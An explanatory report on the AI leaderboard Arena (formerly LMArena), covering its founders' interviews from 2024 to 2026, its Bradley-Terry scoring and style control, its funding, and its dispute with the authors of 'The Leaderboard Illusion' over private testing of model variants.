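# The founders of LMArena on neutrality and the future of AI evaluation: their interviews from 2024 to 2026

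## The founders, the interviews and how the leaderboard works

Arena is a San Francisco company that ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models by popular vote. On its website, a visitor types in a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena uses millions of these votes to compute a free public leaderboard, which AI companies cite when they launch a model. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena (LM for "language model"), then Arena in January 2026.

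The company also sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks. In podcasts and interviews since 2024, its three founders have explained why people should still trust the ranking.

### From a student project to a company

Anastasios Angelopoulos is chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang is chief technology officer and Ion Stoica is chairman, according to *Arena*, a company profile by Lightspeed, one of the investors. Stoica is a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data company Databricks and supervised Chiang's doctoral work. The journalist Matt Quinn reports in *In The Arena*, a 2026 profile of the founders, that Stoica also served as Arena's interim head of machine learning.

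Angelopoulos joined the project from statistics a few months after it began. His doctorate was on making machine learning more reliable. Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) adds that he spent six months of 2024 as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models Arena ranks. The work concerned statistical guarantees for opaque models, so the tie is modest, but he was already working on the leaderboard at the time.

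The project grew out of a rivalry between chatbots from Berkeley and Stanford. In early 2023 Chiang and fellow Berkeley students built Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. They wanted to show that it was better than Stanford's similar chatbot. They first had ChatGPT judge the answers, but this lacked rigor, so they put several models on a website, hid the names and let visitors vote. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a podcast conversation from 2024, Chiang explained the purpose of the design: "the community decides which one is better, not us". The students had good reason to let others judge, since their own model was in the contest.

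Chiang explained why Arena doesn't use a static benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, even though one would have been much less work. He said that an email or a story has no correct version to score against, and that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. Angelopoulos added that nobody can label in advance everything a model might write. Neither founder dismissed static benchmarks. Angelopoulos said that Arena measures a different kind of performance, and Chiang pointed out that developers still need fixed tests to track a model while they build it.

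The site collected 30,000 votes in its first month but then lost users, and Angelopoulos recalled that it did not look promising. Quinn credited the turnaround to OpenAI's decision in 2024 to test an unreleased model there. Traffic rose about tenfold when the model came out. That September the site left LMSYS, the student-run research group that had housed it, and moved to its own address. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave more independence and long-term growth as the reasons. The founders incorporated in April 2025. By the time it last changed its name, Arena was reporting more than five million monthly users, and its rankings had expanded from text to images, video and code.

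### Battles and the Arena score

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user asks anything, two models answer under the labels A and B, and the user votes. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 conference slide by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, shows an example in which answer A misreads the question and answer B is correct and well organized. The user votes for B, and the vote is added to the data.

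Simply counting wins would not do, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength (its Arena score, written R) and ties the gap between two scores to the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of its battles with B. A 20-point lead, which can look decisive in a headline, means winning about 53% of battles, and a 400-point lead means winning ten out of eleven.

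A computer finds the scores that make the votes actually cast most probable. It does this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B and zeros everywhere else, and the vote is the outcome to predict. The fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. The *Chatbot Arena* paper of 2024 uses the same formula with powers of e instead of 10. Multiplying its coefficients by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) converts them to points on the scale of Elo, the rating system used in chess.

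Many people still call the result an "Elo score", although Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. Elo updates a player's rating after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Bradley-Terry calculates ratings from all the votes at once, which suits a model that does not improve between games.

Only the gaps between scores mean anything. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, which is why Angelopoulos could say "There's no maximum ELO" when people wondered whether models had hit the benchmark's ceiling. The method also ranks models that have never been compared directly, by assuming that gaps add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time. A single number cannot describe three models where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or one model that writes fine poetry and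 poor code. Arena addresses the second problem by computing separate leaderboards for categories such as coding and math.

A score becomes more precise as a model collects more votes. If two evenly matched models have met 2,500 times, the standard error of the win rate is one percentage point, or about seven points of Arena score. Halving that error takes four times as many battles. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each score, and since November 2025 it has given each model two ranks. Arena explains that the raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, while the rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. For models near each other at the top, the rank spread better reflects the uncertainty in their order.

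The votes are also uneven, since Arena does not show every pair equally often. The 2024 paper corrects for this by giving more weight to battles between rarely shown pairs, which removes a bias but does not add data about those pairs. University of Michigan researchers tested several rating systems on part of the Chatbot Arena data and checked the rankings against battles they had held back. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Glicko gave the most consistent results when the numbers of comparisons were uneven, while Bradley-Terry was accurate only when they were even. The clearest case for caution is the ranking of a newly listed model with few battles.

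Arena has released the code that computes all its leaderboards, so anyone can check the arithmetic by running the code on the sets of votes that the company makes public.

### Why the founders chose a company

The 2024 Latent Space conversation took place the day after the split from LMSYS became public and seven months before the team had a company. Speaking about trust, Angelopoulos said people could look at the team's profiles and earlier work and see that they were "not like trying to make a buck" or become famous.

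He gave his fullest account of the change in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a second conversation with the same podcast, recorded at the NeurIPS research conference in late 2025. Anjney Midha, then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), found the group at Berkeley and began working with them before they had committed to starting a business. He gave them grants, formed a legal entity for them and told them they could walk away at any time. Sequoia, another venture firm, also gave them a grant. The host recalled Midha saying that he had been Arena's founding chief executive, and Angelopoulos confirmed it.

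The founders considered keeping the project academic or making it a nonprofit. Angelopoulos said that neither would have brought in the resources they needed, and that a company was the only way to scale. He told Quinn that without a company they would have been "resource-starved" and the platform would probably not have survived.

The first half of this is easy to believe. In 2024 he was asking podcast listeners for volunteer programmers, and Chiang was carrying his laptop to meals in case the site went down. Running the models for free users is expensive, and at the end of 2025 Angelopoulos said it was the main use of the company's money, ahead of hiring. Arena buys this computing from the developers whose models it ranks, and he said it gets the same discounts as any other business customer.

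The second half is harder to assess, because he gave no figures for what a nonprofit could have raised. The academic project had already won over the leading labs and gathered 1.5 million votes, which was ample for one overall ranking. Narrower rankings need more users. Only 19% of those votes concerned coding, and in 2025 users working in fields such as medicine or law made up single-digit percentages of the total. If the goal was to build a leaderboard for lawyers, for example, the project would have needed far more users than a student budget could support.

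The 2024 remark may still have been sincere. When LMArena announced the company in April 2025, it admitted that it had not fully worked out the business model and promised that the leaderboard would never favor a provider. But Angelopoulos had given the lack of a profit motive as a reason to trust the team, and that reason no longer applied once the company had investors.

There have been three rounds of funding:

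- **May 2025: $100 million.** a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the seed round. LMArena also named Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and The House Fund. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) supplied the valuation.
- **January 2026: $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.** Felicis and UC Investments led. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) lists a16z, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, LDVP and The House Fund as the other investors.
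- **October 2026: $200 million at $3.1 billion.** Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital and Endeavor Catalyst among the participants, along with a16z, Felicis, AMP PBC, QuantumLight and The House Fund. Preqin's *Arena* adds Acrew Capital.

### The interviews and their hosts

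Several of these investors also publish interviews with the founders, including the only one with all three, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an episode of a16z's podcast. Stoica otherwise appears mostly in short quotations. Chiang and Angelopoulos appeared together on TechCrunch's news podcast Equity, in an episode focused on neutrality (TechCrunch, 2026). Angelopoulos went on 20VC alone, and *Arena CEO* (20VC, 2026) lists the episode's topics.

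| Date | Program and guests | Host's stake in Arena |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Latent Space: Angelopoulos, Chiang | None found; one host is a partner at the venture firm Decibel |
| 29 May 2025 | AI + a16z: all three founders, with Midha | a16z co-led the seed round; Midha incubated the company |
| 6 June 2025 | TBPN: Angelopoulos | None found |
| December 2025 | Latent Space at NeurIPS: Angelopoulos | None found |
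| 12 January 2026 | TBPN, on the second funding round | None found |
| 18 March 2026 | Equity: Angelopoulos, Chiang | None found |
| 2026 | Written profile by Quinn: Angelopoulos, Chiang | Its publisher, Felicis, co-led the second round |
| 3 August 2026 | 20VC: Angelopoulos | None found, though 20VC is also a venture fund |
| September 2026 | Grit, the podcast of Kleiner Perkins | Kleiner Perkins invested in the first two rounds |

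"None found" means that the host's firm is not in the published lists of investors. Those lists are incomplete (the one for the seed round ends with "and others"), so a small holding may be missing from them. The sources for what the founders said also vary in quality. Both Latent Space conversations have transcripts, but the second is machine-generated and full of errors. For TBPN there are only third-party summaries, such as TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $100M to become the people's voice on AI model* (2025). a16z published a list of chapters with its recording.

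The hosts matter because a shareholder gains when listeners trust the leaderboard. Midha is the clearest example. He had set up the company and run it, his firm had just co-led its first funding round, and the episode came out eight days after news of that round. The episode description introduces him as an a16z general partner and does not mention the investment, though a general disclaimer about the firm's holdings appears further down the page. One chapter covers an awkward subject, overfitting and attempts to game the system, but the episode runs more than an hour and a half and no chapter title refers to who pays Arena.

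Hosts without a known stake have asked that sort of question more directly. In 2024 Latent Space raised the suspicion that labs test several versions of a model in private and release only the winner. 20VC asked whether one can be the referee when the players are paying. Equity asked how a benchmark can stay neutral when the companies it ranks are "also their backers". The investor lists up to that date don't support that description, since they include venture firms and the University of California's fund but no AI lab. The labs pay Arena as customers.

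## What the founders mean by neutrality

The founders use "neutral" to make two separate claims. One is that money can't affect a score. The other is that Arena has no opinion of its own about what makes a good answer and leaves that to its users. The claims are often treated as one in interviews, but a ranking that nobody can buy may still depend heavily on its owner's choices.

### The rule on payment

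Angelopoulos explained the rule on money most fully to Latent Space in late 2025. Developers can't pay to put a model on the public leaderboard and "can't pay to take it off either". Arena lists released models regardless of whether the developer is a customer or how well the model did. He said that no one can buy a different score either, because Arena only turns votes into a number.

He called the leaderboard a charity and, in the next sentence, a loss leader, which is a product that a business gives away or sells below cost to attract customers for something else. "Loss leader" is more accurate. Arena earns almost nothing from the ranking itself, but the analyses it sells are based on votes from the free site.

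The no-payment rule appears in interviews, but Arena's leaderboard policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has no clause on payment. The policy does have a related safeguard. Once Arena begins testing a publicly available model, it can't pause or stop the test, and it releases the score at the end, so a developer who expects a bad result can't call the test off. If the payment rule is never going to change, Arena could add it to the policy in one sentence.

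Arena doesn't pay its voters either. According to a summary of TBPN's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), Angelopoulos said that payment would attract people with no real use for the site and so damage the ranking. The students handed out Amazon gift cards on campus to get the first votes. Usage later fell to about 30 people a day, then grew without rewards. In January 2026 Arena was researching ways to reward voters without distorting the results, but it had not introduced any.

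Voters get free use of models they might otherwise have to pay for. Angelopoulos told Latent Space in 2024 that this was why people came. The incentive is fairly harmless, because users get the same access whichever answer they vote for.

### The referee and the paying players

In August 2026, 20VC asked Angelopoulos, "Can you be the referee when the players are paying you?" Its published notes list the question but not his answer. Five months earlier, TechCrunch had asked in *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), an episode of Equity, whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest.

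On that episode of Equity, the founders' answer was "structural neutrality". According to a third-party summary, the term means that users' votes alone determine the scores and that Arena processes the votes with code anyone can inspect. If that is right, what Arena's owners or customers want doesn't matter much, because nobody at the company assigns a score.

The same summary lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as investors. The published investor lists support neither this claim nor TechCrunch's word "backers", and the four companies are probably customers rather than shareholders. The summary also gets Chiang's name wrong, so it is weak evidence.

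The question asked on Equity and 20VC is fair even if no lab owns shares in Arena, because customers also have influence. A lab that owned shares might have a say in how Arena is run, but it would also lose money if people stopped trusting the ranking. A lab that is only a customer doesn't have that stake and can stop buying. If a few labs supply much of Arena's income, each has some leverage whenever its contract comes up for renewal, and Arena's staff would be aware of this even if nobody mentioned the leaderboard.

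Angelopoulos's main reply is that favoritism would ruin the business. In the TBPN summary, even a hypothetical nine-figure payment for the top place would not be worth taking, because it would destroy what Arena sells. He expanded on this in Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, a session for a Stanford course in spring 2026. He said that "every game needs a ref" because players have a reason to judge in their own favor. He argued that neutrality was therefore in Arena's economic interest, because "if we're not neutral, then nobody will believe us", and the business would have no value. Midha, who had set up the company, hosted the session.

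This argument is convincing about an outright sale, because Arena's customers are rivals and any of them would gladly expose a ranking that a competitor had bought. It is less convincing about small favors, which may never be discovered and so may never hurt Arena's reputation. Credit rating agencies made much the same argument before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks issuing mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many of the top-rated securities failed.

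Arena is better placed than those agencies were, because its customers don't pay for the rating itself and it publishes its code. It releases only a fraction of the votes, though, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the whole leaderboard. In a16z's investment announcement, *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's substantial challenges. This is more cautious than saying that the company's structure is enough to keep it neutral.

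### What Arena still decides

Even with no money involved, somebody has to decide which votes count and how to present the results. Arena's policy restricts some of these decisions and leaves others open.

| Decision | What limits Arena | What Arena decides |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | A model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes | When the score is stable enough to publish |
| Retirement | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Whether to retire a model that is outdated or that cheaper rivals beat |
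| Sampling | At least 20% of battles are between public models only | How many extra battles to give new and leading models |
| Filtering votes | Arena has promised to log changes in method since July 2025 | Which votes look like duplicates, cheating or random clicking |
| Categories | Same promise | Which categories exist and which prompts belong in them |
| Default view | Same promise | Which adjustments apply to the ranking that visitors see first |

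Sampling is probably the least worrying of these, because the weighting of votes should keep extra battles from pushing a model's score up.

Filtering and categories have more direct effects. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that a method for removing repeated prompts, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, discarded around 10% of all votes. Another filter discarded less than 4% by removing conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 Arena began dropping votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The next month it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes, which shrank the category.

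These changes have sensible reasons, and the log contains no evidence that Arena made them to help a customer. But they make "users decide" an incomplete description, because Arena decides which users' votes to count and under which heading.

The description applies even less well to Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out multi-step tasks. It relies on signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, rather than on preference votes alone. In September 2026 Arena redefined one of these signals, steerability, to give models credit for needing fewer corrections. In October it began using an AI model to judge which of an agent's commands had failed, which caused many models to move in the rankings. Arena itself defines success on this leaderboard, so the argument from structural neutrality doesn't apply.

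### Style control

Arena's opinion about what makes a good answer is most visible in style control. People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. Style control estimates how much length and formatting help an answer win, then removes their effect from the score.

It does this by adding terms to the regression that produces Arena scores. The original version, which LMSYS (2024) published, measured differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. With length alone, the equation is:

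log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (extra length of A's answer)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The computer estimates c and the strengths together from the votes. Because the equation already accounts for which models were competing, c measures the additional effect of extra length.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, and its answers are always longer by about the same amount. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. If c multiplied by the extra length is 0.25, subtracting it leaves 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−0.155)), or about 54%. A's lead shrinks from about 70 Arena points to about 27.

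The adjusted figure estimates how often A would win if both models wrote answers of equal length. Angelopoulos told Latent Space in 2024 that the method isolates this effect only under certain conditions, which Arena can't always verify. One problem is that an answer may be longer because it contains more information. If users prefer a recipe that gives the oven temperature to one that leaves it out, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length and underrate the model that included the temperature.

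When LMSYS first applied the adjustment, the rankings of several well-known models changed, although the votes stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

At that time style control was optional, and a Latent Space host said he had expected it to become the default. Angelopoulos replied that this would introduce the team's opinion, and asked "why should our opinion be the one?" He suggested holding a poll. The host answered that having no opinion is also an opinion, and a moment later someone said "There's no neutral choice here." The transcript attributes this line to Chiang, but it mislabels other short remarks, so the words may be the host's. The point is correct either way, because choosing whether to adjust the votes for length means deciding whether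 length is a distraction or a merit.

Arena later made style control the default on its main leaderboards. It probably did so before mid-July 2025, when its changelog begins, because the log doesn't record the switch. In August 2025, according to the log, Arena returned the web search leaderboard to unadjusted scores because style seemed to work differently there, which implies that adjustment was already normal elsewhere.

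The log doesn't include a reason for the switch, but Angelopoulos gave one on Frontier Systems: people tend to like longer responses, so Arena adjusts for length to "make sure that doesn't affect the ranking". In 2024 he had said it was unclear whether such biases were good or bad, and that the team tried not to make value judgments about them. By 2026 Arena had made a value judgment by adjusting for length, though it is a reasonable one that most people who want to know which model is more capable would probably agree with.

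The same method can remove the effect of almost anything Arena can measure, so somebody has to decide which effects to remove. In May 2026 Arena corrected for a tendency to favor the answer on the left in one type of battle, which seems uncontroversial. Correcting for tone is more debatable, because some users may well want a cheerful chatbot. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an experiment from April 2025 that added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. Correcting for speed is debatable too. The TBPN summary reports that Arena equalizes the speed of the two answers in a battle because speed affects votes. This makes the comparison of quality cleaner, but it leaves out a real disadvantage of slow models for people in a hurry.

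### Who votes, and whether they are good judges

Style control doesn't correct for an answer that is concise, plainly formatted and wrong. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they find it hard to spot a mistake stated confidently.

The founders often respond to doubts about voters by pointing to how many there are. On Equity they compared the leaderboard to an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to many users and measures which does better. Angelopoulos said on Frontier Systems that users rarely agree with one another, but that their preferences become surprisingly predictable in large numbers. Collecting more votes averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't correct a weakness that most voters share. If most people are slightly too impressed by a confident tone, the leaderboard will still reflect that after ten million votes.

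In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the independent software developer Willison (2025) called the site the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation" and pointed out that billions of dollars of investment now depended on its scores. He had also republished Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference, which showed that a developer could tailor a model to voters' taste.

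*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) comes from critics with more at stake, since some of them worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The paper mainly criticizes unequal access to testing. It is fairly generous about voters, accepting that users' open-ended questions can capture real uses that a model's creators didn't foresee.

Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and Meta holds a large stake in it. Scale launched a competing ranking in September 2025, so it stands to gain if people lose faith in Arena's voters. But its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also covers users' preferences and has a section on style control. Scale competes with Arena over who should vote and how to analyze the results, and seems to accept the basic idea of evaluating models by users' preferences.

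Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Angelopoulos. When a student asked on Frontier Systems whether a model could rank higher by agreeing to unethical requests, Angelopoulos said that people "just do not like refusals" and that this certainly affects the rankings. Arena filters out the worst material, but a cautious model may still lose votes on the rest for being cautious. He had considered separate rankings for models at each level of permissiveness, similar to film ratings, but Arena had not built them. He also said that Arena was working on a tool to grade factual accuracy, which it would have little reason to build if votes already measured accuracy well.

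His most direct defense dates from 2024, when he told Latent Space that Arena doesn't claim to represent the world: "We represent the people that come and vote." He and Chiang described those people as early adopters, often developers, and some who simply liked games. By late 2025 about a quarter of users wrote software for a living, according to surveys and an analysis of their prompts. According to the Equity summary, 5–6% are "verified domain experts", but this looks like a misunderstanding. Arena's changelog gives a similar figure, 5.5%, for the share of prompts that Arena classes as expert. Arena chooses these prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they require, so an amateur could write one.

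The 2024 answer works as a defense of neutrality, because a poll can report its respondents' views fairly even if they are unusual people. But the claims made for Arena have since grown. In late 2025 Angelopoulos said that Arena gives "the whole world sort of ground truth" about how well models serve real users. Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval for AI, and wrote in the same announcement about hospitals trusting diagnoses. A hospital would first need to know whether Arena's voters can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

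Angelopoulos came close to accepting this on Frontier Systems. He said the real question about Arena was "is it the right metric?", not whether developers could game it, and that reasonable people could disagree. His solution is to attract more users and divide the votes more finely, so that a law firm can look only at legal questions. That would help a firm whose work differs from the average user's, but not much if the people voting on legal answers don't check whether the cited cases exist.

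## Private testing before release and the reply to critics

Arena lets developers enter unreleased models in battles under code names, see the results privately, and then decide which model to publish. In September 2024, seven months before the best-known critique of this practice, a host of Latent Space raised with the founders a common suspicion that labs test five anonymous models and release the one with the highest score.

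Chiang replied that labs struggle to evaluate their own models and that Arena wanted to help. Angelopoulos agreed that picking the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner, which statisticians call selection bias or the winner's curse, but he didn't think it mattered much on Arena. He said the bias with only five models is small compared with the ordinary variation among voters, and that it fades as votes keep arriving after a model's release. Arena could also widen its confidence intervals to allow for the number of models tested, he said, although it wasn't doing so.

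### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose a lab tests five equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 6 points, which is about what 3,400 battles between evenly matched models would give. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look about 7 points too strong. With 27 variants, the figure is 2 standard errors, or about 12 points. A model with a 12-point lead over another would be expected to win just under 52% of their battles.

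Now suppose the lab releases the winner, and nine tenths of the votes in its final score are new. The new votes are as likely to overrate the model as to underrate it, so only the old tenth is biased. The 7-point bias falls to 0.7 points, and the 12-point bias to 1.2.

The adjustment Angelopoulos mentioned is the Bonferroni correction. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score, and a lab with five variants has five chances of a miss. The correction divides the 5% by five, which gives each variant a 99% interval. In the example, the interval grows from about ±12 points to ±15, or to ±19 with 27 variants. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but it doesn't lower the winner's score, so the model would keep its place in the order.

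Angelopoulos was right about noise in the long run, but the bias is greatest at launch, when companies like to cite their rank. At the time, Arena could announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those cast during private testing.

### When one variant really is more popular

The example assumed that the variants were equally good, but labs test variants because they expect some to be better than others. Suppose the true Arena scores of the five variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variant with the highest measured score will then come out about 24 points above the average one. About 22 of those points will be real, and the other two will disappear as new votes come in.

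"Real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer that variant. If their taste is a good guide to quality, the lab has found its best model, but if the variant mainly suits those voters, it will keep its lead on Arena and may not lead anywhere else.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a report by the technology site 404 Media, says users were confused because the model seemed no better to them than others ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it had released. In a statement that Willison republished, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to examine, promised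 to rank the public version as well, and said it would update its policies.

Two months later Angelopoulos told TBPN there was "a little bit of weirdness" about the release, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $100M to become the people's voice* (2025). He didn't dwell on it, and said he wanted Meta to succeed because open models help the whole field. His comments were much milder than Arena's own statement. He also didn't address a problem for his 2024 argument, which is that fresh votes can't correct the score of a model that voters really do like.

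### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The main critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, appeared at the end of the same month. It grew out of Cohere's experience as a competitor. In late 2024, Cohere's researchers noticed that their open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in few battles. They asked Arena why, and during the discussion they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private.

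The researchers then audited 243 models from 42 developers, using about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. Public data left out the private variants, so they collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images had 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic labs. The researchers acknowledge that Meta's total may look unusual partly because the three months coincided with its preparations for a major launch.

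The second complaint was about data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's received 19.2%. The top four developers, which also included Meta and Anthropic, received an estimated 62.8% in total. This matters because a developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to it, and can learn what they ask. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

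To test how much such data helps, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a static benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the better answers. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved their answers to Arena-style questions but not their general knowledge.

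### Arena's reply

Arena published a rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and Angelopoulos discussed the paper again on the Latent Space podcast in December 2025. He called it unscientific and said its authors had since corrected some of its errors but not all. The podcast's show notes went further, saying that Arena's response had "demolished" the paper's claims. Arena was right about some of the disputed points but hardly addressed others.

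The first version of the paper said that testing ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points. Arena correctly objected that this figure came from a simulation and depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. To get 100 points from ten variants, their true scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points. A revision in May 2025 lowered the estimate to about 50 points for 20 variants but left the old figure in a summary box. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the boost was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

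But Arena's figure covers only luck, while the researchers had simulated variants that really differed. Arena separates the two effects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and says that helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a reasonable defense of testing, but a weaker defense of a ranking in which one developer has chosen its model from 27 candidates, another has entered its only one, and readers can't tell which is which.

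Willison made a similar complaint, which still stands, about Arena's first public response. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. He was disappointed that Arena skipped the point he found most interesting, that developers could submit dozens of models, publish the winner and leave no trace of the others.

**Arena answered the criticism about different scores for the same model.** The researchers had entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and received scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that they had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped at about ±27 and ±20 points. With intervals that wide, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about a third of the time. The revised paper added the intervals. The result still shows that a difference of a few places in the ranking can mean little,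 but this reflects noise rather than favoritism. In a second test, two slightly different versions of a larger model scored up to 38 points apart.

The dispute over Arena's alleged neglect of open models is mostly about wording. Angelopoulos said the paper had claimed that about 9% of sampled models were open source and 60% closed, when the real split was "more like sixty forty". His summary leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything needed to build them. The paper counts these separately, at 29.7%, and puts fully open-source models at 8.8%. Together they make up 38.5%, close to the 40.9% in Arena's reply. The two sides roughly agree on the split, but they disagree about whether it's fair and how much of the data should go to a few large developers.

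Arena only partly answered the charge of secrecy. It pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy LMSYS (2024) published allowed anonymous testing with private results, but it didn't mention testing several variants of the same model. Anyone who heard the 2024 podcast episode would have known that people suspected this was happening, and neither founder denied it. A small lab that had only read the rules might not have known it could ask to test several variants.

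Arena disputed the claim that it reserved private testing for a few favored developers. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena's count includes models that read images, while the paper counted four Cohere models on the main leaderboard and said they were part of its own experiment. Arena's numbers weaken the claim of favoritism but don't affect the finding about Meta.

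Arena partly answered the criticism about training on its data. It noted that the experiment measured the 112% relative gain, from 23.5% to 49.9%, on Arena-Hard, a static benchmark with an AI judge, so it didn't show the same gain on Arena itself. That's a fair limit on the claim. However, Arena had designed Arena-Hard to track its own ranking, and the reply offered no experiment showing that Arena's data gives developers no advantage.

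Angelopoulos also defended private testing by saying that users love it. A good example is Nano Banana, the code name of a Google image model that became hugely popular after appearing on Arena in 2025. The model brought in so many requests for images that Arena had to add a filter in September. But users' enjoyment does not affect whether a ranking is fair to developers.

He asked "who cares about putting unreleased models" on the leaderboard. Leaving them out is sensible for someone choosing a model, because nobody can use a model that the developer has dropped. But the leaderboard also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested. Arena could print "best of 27" beside a score without revealing anything about the other 26.

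The paper was on the program of NeurIPS 2025, where Angelopoulos gave the interview. The abstract on the conference site attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. Singh, Nan and colleagues otherwise kept their main findings in the conference slides, including the experiments with private variants and the risk of overfitting.

### Can new prompts prevent overfitting?

In the same interview, Angelopoulos described Arena as a benchmark that is "constantly fresh" and "does not suffer overfitting", because new data keeps coming in. In the show notes, this became "immune to overfitting". He has a point about memorization, because a developer can train a model on the answers to a static benchmark but can't know exactly what Arena's users will type tomorrow.

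A developer can still make a good guess at what Arena's users will ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. About a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and in March 2025 the share exceeded a quarter. About 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Arena filters repeated prompts before it computes scores, which reduces the reward for memorizing them. But a developer with months of prompts and votes can also learn what kinds of questions users ask and which sort of answer they like. Maverick could give answers that voters enjoyed even to questions it hadn't seen before.

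The mix of prompts changes over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. This makes Arena harder to overfit, but it also makes the scores of retired models less reliable, since they rest on older prompts. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the battles from one kind to the other. When they retired one model halfway through, the final order of the models changed. They had given the models sharply different strengths, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change the ranking but doesn't measure how often this happens on Arena.

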